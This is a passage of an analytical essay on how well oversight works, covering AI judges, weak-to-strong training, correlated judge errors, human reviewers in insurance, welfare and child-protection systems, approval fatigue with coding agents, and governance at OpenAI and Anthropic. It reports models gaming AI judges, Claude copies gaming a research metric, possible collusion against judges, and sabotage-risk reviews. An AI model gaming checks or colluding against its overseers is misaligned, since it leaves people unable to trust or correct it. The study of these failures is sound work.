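Engels and colleagues fitted the model to results from four games between language models. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated the chance of success with the best number of steps at 13.5 per cent in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor; 10.0 per cent in a search for faults that a model had hidden in code; and 9.4 per cent in a simulated attempt to contain an AI. The estimate for debate was 51.7 per cent, but a judge who guesses in a two-sided debate is right half the time. In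 all four games, the chance of success generally fell as the gap widened.

The risk also accumulates if developers repeat the process for each new generation of AI. If each repetition has a 5 per cent chance of permanent failure, the probability that they are still in control drops below one half at the fourteenth repetition.

The percentages are rough because the researchers instructed models to play the adversary, measured general ability using a public website's ratings of chatbots, and assumed that success at one step doesn't affect the next. The debate game also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate against the judge, like the auditor and contractor in Tirole's model.

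The gap in ability between overseer and AI may not be the best predictor of whether oversight fails. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to satisfy fixed AI judges on school mathematics problems. In one pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while the share that was correct fell from 33 to 25 per cent. Across 12 pairings, the judges that could better tell right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less badly. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead in ability over the model it judged was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of the ability gap, and nearly all the judges were larger than the models they judged. But if Wang is right, testing the overseer's accuracy may reveal more than comparing its general ability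 with the AI's.

A chain also requires weaker systems to teach stronger ones. In the usual experiment, a weak model labels examples, a strong model trains on those labels, and researchers measure how far the strong model gets from the weak model's score toward the score it could reach with perfect labels. If the weak model scores 60, and the strong model scores 75 with the weak model's labels and could score 80 with perfect ones, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

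Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI improve such methods. Two researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days and recovered 0.97. The copies' best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some copies tried to game the measure, and the researchers had to find and disqualify those results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

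### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge can't correct a mistake that it would have made itself. Shared errors can make several layers of checks fail together, so multiplying their individual failure rates underestimates the chance that all of them fail. AI models can share errors for many reasons, including similar designs and training data.

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a measure of their similarity has to account for chance agreement. If each is right on 90 per cent of questions and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of them. If the actual figure is 91 per cent, their similarity beyond chance is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway from unrelated errors to complete agreement.

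*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this calculation with a measure called CAPA. It counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, and it accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. A score of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would.

Nine models then marked the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, and the average correlation between resemblance and marks was 0.84. Some of that correlation reflects ability, since good models tend to resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjustment for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B,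 although Llama had scored 51 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

Goel and colleagues also found that strong models learn more from weak teachers that differ from them, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, oversight by AI will become less independent as people come to rely on it more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the second finding with a different measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

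Later work shows how this affects panels of AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By a standard formula, those ten are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three scored 89.61 per cent and the best single judge scored 89.55. Using a different type of AI judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two types erred in many of the same places.

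Litvak found that pooling the reviewers raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but the answers were combined differently. When several critics search for flaws, only one of them has to find each flaw, whereas a majority vote fails if most of the judges share a blind spot. Pooling critics also combines their false alarms, which someone then has to separate from the real errors.

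In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from different models rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent after discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model did not improve. Choosing judges whose errors don't overlap is difficult, though, because it requires knowing where each one goes wrong. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find out. This is practical while people can supply the right answers, but it becomes harder on the tasks where they most need AI judges.

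## Records of oversight in deployed systems

Unlike an experimenter, an insurer or a job centre seldom knows which of its system's recommendations are wrong. It may have records of how long its reviewers took and how often they disagreed with the system, and courts and inquiries can sometimes obtain them. These records describe decisions with real consequences, but they are harder to interpret than experimental results.

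### Reviews that lasted seconds

In 2023 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. Three doctors denied about 264,000 claims in total in January and February 2022.

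Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, which is presumably why Cigna still had doctors sign the denials. Former executives said that an ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the claims were worth, so Cigna had simply paid the smaller ones. Once doctors could sign denials in batches, rejecting those claims saved money. In 2014, when Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the system, it expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 a claim, so having a doctor open each file would have used up the saving.

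Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payments. It also denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. That denial is hard to reconcile with a review time of 1.2 seconds, which is too short to open a patient's file.

The timings don't show how many of the denials were wrong, and a simple list may be right about most claims. Appeals don't reliably show the error rate either, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. ProPublica later reported that in a different Cigna programme, for older Americans, patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance and won about 80 per cent of those appeals. Of every 100 refusals, appeals reversed about 16 and upheld about four, and patients didn't appeal the other 80. People probably appeal when they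 have a good case, so the error rate among those 80 could be much lower.

A court can ask for details about oversight that a journalist can't get. European data protection law restricts important decisions made solely by automated means, and an organisation can't avoid the restriction by inventing a human role. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes official European guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this rule to Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the reviewers were qualified to judge and had not given the drivers a personal hearing.

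A lower court had accepted Uber's account of the same reviews two years earlier. The appeal judges wanted to know what the reviewers had contributed. American judges increasingly failed to ask the same question about employers' grievance procedures in the cases Edelman studied.

### What an override rate can show

Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three profiles. Staff changed the assigned profile in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, according to official data reported by Mileszyk and Tarkowski (2020) in *Automating Society Report 2020*. Other research puts the share somewhat higher, at under 4 per cent.

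It is tempting to conclude that the staff were rubber stamps. But a perfect reviewer would also override less than 1 per cent of the decisions of a system that was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Suppose that three offices each make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions:

| | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, alert reviewers | 10 | 10, all justified | 0 |
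| Poor system, passive reviewers | 200 | 10, all justified | 190 |
| Poor system, reviewers who override at random | 200 | 200, of which 40 justified | 320 |

The first two offices both have an override rate of 1 per cent, but one of them is doing a flawless job. The third has by far the highest rate and would do better without reviewers. Telling these offices apart requires knowing how often reviewers override the system when it is wrong and how often when it is right.

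Nobody could calculate this for Poland because there was no agreed way to tell which profile was correct. The ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60 per cent of people in the middle group and 20 per cent in each of the others, and it later changed the proportions. A profile therefore partly reflected how the ministry wanted to divide its budget, and even a clerk who knew the job seeker well had no standard for judging it wrong.

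GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that, in an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job-centre staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work. This suggests that the low rate did not reflect confidence in the system. Some staff nevertheless treated the computer as the final authority, while others used the profile as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted.

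*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it. For example, if a clerk chooses a different answer to an interview question, the algorithm produces a different profile and the log records no disagreement. The official figure therefore understates how much influence staff had, though they may not have used it well.

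Managers discouraged changes, so automation bias doesn't fully explain the reluctance. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, traces it to policy, the organisation, professional practice and the technology. Laboratory experiments hold most of these factors constant, so they can't measure how much of the problem is due to the workplace rather than the individual.

### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

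A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a comparison that is not available for Poland. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

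The county later discovered that the tool had been using some wrong inputs, such as zeros where a family had a record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the screeners should have seen and compared them with those they saw. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The screeners took the tool into account but did not always follow it. Among cases with a correct score high enough for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 per cent before the tool was introduced to 71 per cent afterwards. They investigated only 66 per cent of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

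Screeners did better when the tool missed a danger. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and around 30 per cent of the rest. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they were about as likely to investigate however low the displayed score was. The visits that followed suggest that the screeners judged well. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families with an understated score between 11 and 15, but to only 15 per cent of the others in that range.

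This study is the best evidence from real work that people can catch an algorithm's errors, but screeners still accepted most of the mistaken mandatory labels. Some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons the score didn't capture. Most of the errors were also small. The "correct" score was only what the model would have predicted with the right inputs, so the study can't show whether screeners noticed when the model itself was wrong.

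The screeners may never have realised that the score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could reach the right decision anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to this information, time to use it and earlier training in making these decisions without a score were key reasons for the result. The tool did not explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or persuaded screeners that they didn't need to look at the records.

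Cigna's doctors also had years of training, but they didn't have the file or the time to read it. Polish clerks had plenty of information from meeting job seekers in person, but some had managers who didn't want changes. Allegheny's screeners had the information and were free to act on it, since they could set aside even the mandatory label if a supervisor agreed. The study was retrospective and could not test these conditions separately. Still, the comparison suggests that expertise helps little without information from a source other than the algorithm, and that neither helps much if the reviewer isn't allowed to disagree.

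### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the compliance officers who checked tax records against a separate source. Before it began, the Department of Human Services compared welfare recipients' declared income with their tax records and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, of which its officers had time to investigate about 20,000. An officer would contact the recipient and, if necessary, the employer, and use payslips to work out what the person had earned in each fortnight. The officers needed payslips because benefits depended on fortnightly income, while the tax record gave only a total for a longer period.

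After a pilot in 2015, the department automated the process in 2016. The department wrote to recipients and asked them to confirm or correct their income online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, the system spread the total income on their tax record evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average. The department could now send 20,000 letters a week.

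Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully declaring no income. The tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, an average of A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. Under a simplified version of the real rules, in which benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of 13 fortnights and issues a debt of A$2,600. She owes nothing, and a compliance officer with her payslips would have seen this at once.

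The EDPS blames the targets that rewarded staff for volume. Those targets mattered, but a more careful reviewer would still have lacked the payslips, because gathering them was no longer the department's job.

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, gave the first warnings that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging, stated that no new legislation was necessary, and promised savings of more than A$1 billion.

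Once the letters went out, people inside and outside government raised warnings. Welfare groups and journalists collected cases of false debts over the summer of 2016–17. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department that the department was in effect stealing from its customers. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt, and he and other members cancelled debts for that reason. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the practice was unlawful.

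Many of these people understood the problem, but none of them could stop the system. Taylor could only report her concerns, because she had no authority over the method. The tribunal could cancel the debt in front of it, but its decisions at that level were unpublished and set no precedent. An appeal would have produced a published ruling, but the department didn't appeal and kept using the method. A recipient who won her case removed only her own debt, while the system might send 20,000 more letters that week.

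The bodies with wider powers depended on the departments for information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and recommended making it clearer and fairer, but did not rule on whether it was lawful. Ministers then cited his report to defend the scheme. The Department of Social Services left the 2018 legal advice in draft and did not act on it. When a recipient challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019 with help from a legal aid service, the department recalculated the debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide.

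In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that the debts had no proper legal basis. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November, and a few days later it conceded a second court case. The Federal Court later estimated that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Cabinet had been misled, and that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed this by failing to ask why the legal advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding against him. The Commission also found that the two departments had misled the Ombudsman. It heard from two mothers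 whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt demands. The government refunded the money after the sons had died.

An accident could explain why the formula was flawed in 2015, but not why it stayed in use for four more years. At several points officials could have found out whether the scheme was lawful, and they chose to leave the question open. The Commission could establish this because it could compel witnesses and obtain internal emails. The tribunal members who had been right in 2017 didn't have those powers.

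### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent can send hundreds of requests to the one person it works for, which reverses the proportions of the Cigna case. A coding agent may ask permission to read a file, run a test, install a package and delete a folder within a few minutes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user has to supervise the agent while trying to finish her own work. Approval fatigue develops as she learns that nearly every request is harmless and that clicking "yes" keeps the work moving.

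Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97 per cent of its permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of its plans. People seem to give plans more thought because a plan is easier to assess than a single command and arrives before the work is done. Some of the rejections must be matters of taste, though. The 97 per cent approval rate is also ambiguous, as Poland's is, because it might be about right if nearly all the commands were safe.

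Anthropic had a research vendor test 1,053 paid professionals. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Of the participants, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. Anthropic's automated classifier, called auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

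Anthropic was arguing for replacing most human approvals with that classifier, which became the default for individual and team customers in August 2026. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The 13.6 per cent figure would have to be wrong by a very wide margin for the oversight to have been effective.

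The results also show that a person would add little as a second check. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and people caught six of them. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed were evidently harder than average for people too.

Many users had already weakened the check. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These users circumvented a safeguard, but it was meant mainly for their own protection, and they had a fair complaint about how it worked.

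Experienced users rely less on approvals but don't stop supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work by the agent between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. In Baum and Laux's terms, experienced users acted less as a gate and more as a switch.

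Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible but generous. When it classified the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Those are reasons to steer an assistant, and most may have had nothing to do with preventing harm. People who persist for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. An interruption is also useful only if it comes before the action finishes. A user who is watching closely can halt a long rewrite of a program, but probably not a deletion that takes half a second.

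Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. When other companies used Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement was visible for 87 per cent of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent in highly complex ones, where a person would find errors hardest to spot afterwards. Anthropic can't see every check that its customers carry out, so both percentages may be too low.

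Review can still work when the reviewer is not the person waiting for the agent to finish. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a UK government test in July 2026 in which a human reviewer refused an agent's harmful contribution.

### Skills that fade

A reviewer who has the file, the time and the authority still needs to know what a good decision looks like, and she may have learned that by doing the work herself. Automation takes away the routine cases that would give her practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

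Some of the most direct evidence from medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), a study of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths on the screen. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without the tool, some from the three months before the centres introduced it and some from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

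A fall of six percentage points within a few months is large, perhaps suspiciously large for such experienced doctors. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. The doctors might also have lost the habit of searching the whole screen rather than the ability to recognise an adenoma, and a habit should be easier to restore. Either loss could cause a doctor to miss an adenoma when working without the tool or when the tool fails to highlight it.

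Allegheny's screeners learned to read a family's records before they had scores to consult. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not say whether later screeners, who will have seen scores from their first day, would catch the same mistakes.

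## Case reports on checks inside and around AI companies

Researchers can calculate an override rate for a benefits office that reviews thousands of claims, but not for a board of directors. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) may go years between decisions that seriously test its board or its safety policy. Outsiders know about these checks mainly from a few episodes, pieced together from company statements, securities filings, leaks and the accounts of people who left.

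Those episodes may make checks look worse than they are, because failures attract more attention than successes. A safety officer who persuades a team to delay a launch by a fortnight seldom makes the news. Suppose 100 checks come under pressure and 10 fail. If the public hears about 8 of the failures and 5 of the 90 successes, 8 of the 13 known cases are failures, or 62 per cent, although the true rate is 10 per cent. Companies can also conceal failures, which makes checks look better than they are. Readers can therefore use these cases to learn how checks fail, but not to estimate how often they fail.

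### OpenAI's board

In 2023 OpenAI's directors had more formal power over their chief executive than most boards do. They governed a non-profit that controlled the company's commercial arm, and investors in that arm, including Microsoft, had no vote. The directors had a duty to the non-profit's mission of developing AI that benefits all of humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

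On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman had a deal to return as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

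The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not keep the company running without him. Once Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff, the directors risked losing them. The employees' motives were probably mixed. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Many of them also trusted him, and the board had given them no reason to distrust him.

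OpenAI's account rests on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the company summarised in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board lacked accurate information about the company long before it discovered the limits of its power. On either account, the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous release, so the episode is not evidence of whether a board could stop one.

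The next challenge to the board's power came in December 2024, when OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control over its commercial arm and turning that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. OpenAI argued that it needed more capital than investors would put into the old structure. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, it agreed in May 2025 to keep the non-profit in control.

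The conversion went ahead in October 2025 under an agreement with both attorneys general. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. But when the agreement took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if it got in the way of selling shares to the public. Still, OpenAI would have to ask them. The attorneys general, who had no shares in the company and no need to work there, achieved more in 2025 than the board did in 2023.

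### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation, gave outsiders the power to choose most of its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who Anthropic (2026) says hold no equity in the company and provide "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 before a planned public share sale, the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

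The trust's majority is narrow. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the board has seven seats. The trust fills three directly, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have the majority, fill three more. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but it cannot appoint or remove that person unless the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, consents. If the committee refuses, it can put the question to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

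The Nasdaq stock exchange normally requires an independent nominating committee. It exempts "controlled companies", and the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore lets a founder help decide whether to accept the trust's fourth director.

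That fourth director matters because a board split three against three has no majority. In early October 2026 the seat was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so Anthropic's management would have won a vote that split the two groups. The trust could have changed this by filling the seat. It had appointed directors before, including Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April.

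The trust has no direct control over products. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. A trustee who thinks a release is dangerous can advise the company, but to stop the release the trust would have to replace directors and hope that the new ones intervened in time. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust might not be able to remove a majority of the directors.

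It is harder to establish who can change the trust. Its terms were still secret four days before the filing, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described three routes: the trustees could agree a change with the board, they could agree one with the shareholders, or a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could make one without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined an older charter, in which one way to reach the required threshold included winning a majority of the founders' own shares. In June 2026, Fortune still wrote that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

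The effect of such a clause depends on which votes count. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counts, nobody can abolish the trust without them, and they need the support of only some of the other shareholders to abolish it. If it doesn't count, investors decide, and the trust exists to balance their financial interests. There is still a reasonable case for letting shareholders override the trust. The trustees choose their own successors, so otherwise nobody could correct them if they became foolish or corrupt.

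An investor who thought Anthropic was ignoring the trust's terms would struggle to enforce them. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that to sue, an outside shareholder or group must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting power for a year beforehand and throughout the lawsuit. At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, a tenth of the company would be worth $150 billion. The necessary stake would be somewhat smaller, because Anthropic's business partners hold shares without votes, but very few investors could afford it. Everyone else would depend on the trustees, the company or the founders' holding company to enforce the agreement.

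### Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

A safety framework, unlike a board or trust, is meant to settle in advance what a company will do. Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of capability and the company couldn't put adequate protections in place first.

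On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer commits to following the industry recommendations if its rivals don't. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case for its safety. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

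Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had been less decisive than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a lengthy laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had been slow to act. It might also be impossible for one company to achieve some of the protections the old policy envisaged for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined those protections so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

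Anthropic's main argument was the familiar one about falling behind less careful rivals. It added that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive had also cited competitors when explaining the change to TIME, and that a board member preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Flexibility has advantages. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were mostly chat programs, and a rule written for chat programs may be pointless or harmful for agents that write software. But the same argument would justify dropping almost any burdensome promise once a competitor appeared, and Anthropic already had competitors when it wrote that policy. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.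 Anthropic did at least announce and explain the change, and it published the old and new versions, so anyone can see what it gave up.

A promise is weak if the company that made it can also rewrite or reinterpret it. Suppose a developer has promised to hold back a model until it has built a certain safeguard, and the delay would cost $500 million. Openly breaking the promise would cost $800 million in lost trust, so the developer waits. But if the wording is loose enough for the developer to argue that the promise never covered this model, and the argument halves the damage to its reputation, releasing the model would cost $400 million, and the developer would release it. A rule matters most when obeying it is expensive, which is also when a narrow reading will seem most reasonable to the people who have to pay.

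In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without protections that the company's own framework required. OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, which it did not believe this model could do.

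OpenAI may have read the rule as its drafters intended. But the company wrote the rule, tested the model, interpreted the wording and stood to gain from the release. The framework gave no outsider the authority to decide which reading was correct. The allegation had legal weight only because a California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

Anthropic's policy also leaves most judgements inside the company. The chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed, then inform the board and the trust. The same two people propose changes to the policy. The board approves changes after consulting the trust, which has no vote on them. Anthropic issued four versions of the policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026, although a revision can strengthen a rule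 as well as weaken it.

Under one provision, management cannot decide alone. Both the board and the trust must approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. A veto makes sense here because competitors' behaviour is the excuse a company under pressure is most likely to use. But it is unclear who decides when the argument is important enough to require approval, and Sharma suggests that investors ask who makes sure the company gets that approval.

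### METR's reviews

An outside reviewer can at least tell the public whether a company's reasoning is sound. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from Anthropic's models, with access to material the public can't see.

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues describe the report as practice for future obligations. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers received the complete report, a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, samples of test data, and internal evidence behind an earlier decision about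 the models' capabilities. They also interviewed staff and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, though they could not publish the answers.

The details Anthropic removed from the public version concerned how it trains its models and filters their training data, how successive models differ, and how its internal research is going. METR judged these redactions small and mostly justified by the risk of misuse or by commercial secrecy. It asked for a summary of the missing evidence on how much the models had improved, because its conclusions depended on that evidence. Anthropic then added some of this information to the public report. METR also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers know that nobody altered the rest.

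Anthropic largely set the scope of METR's review. It chose the models, defined sabotage, listed nine ways it might happen and gave METR four criteria for judging the redactions. METR chose its own follow-up questions, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low.

The process seems to have improved the report. An earlier draft of the review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some issues disappeared because Anthropic revised its text, while some in the final review were new. Improvements like this usually go unrecorded, and outsiders know about this one only because METR mentioned the earlier count in a footnote.

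METR (2026) reviewed a later report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, reading both the 11 February version and a revision it received on 3 March. METR published its verdict on 12 March, before Anthropic had updated the public text to match the revision, so readers at first couldn't see the revised version that METR had assessed. METR promised another review if the eventual changes affected its opinion.

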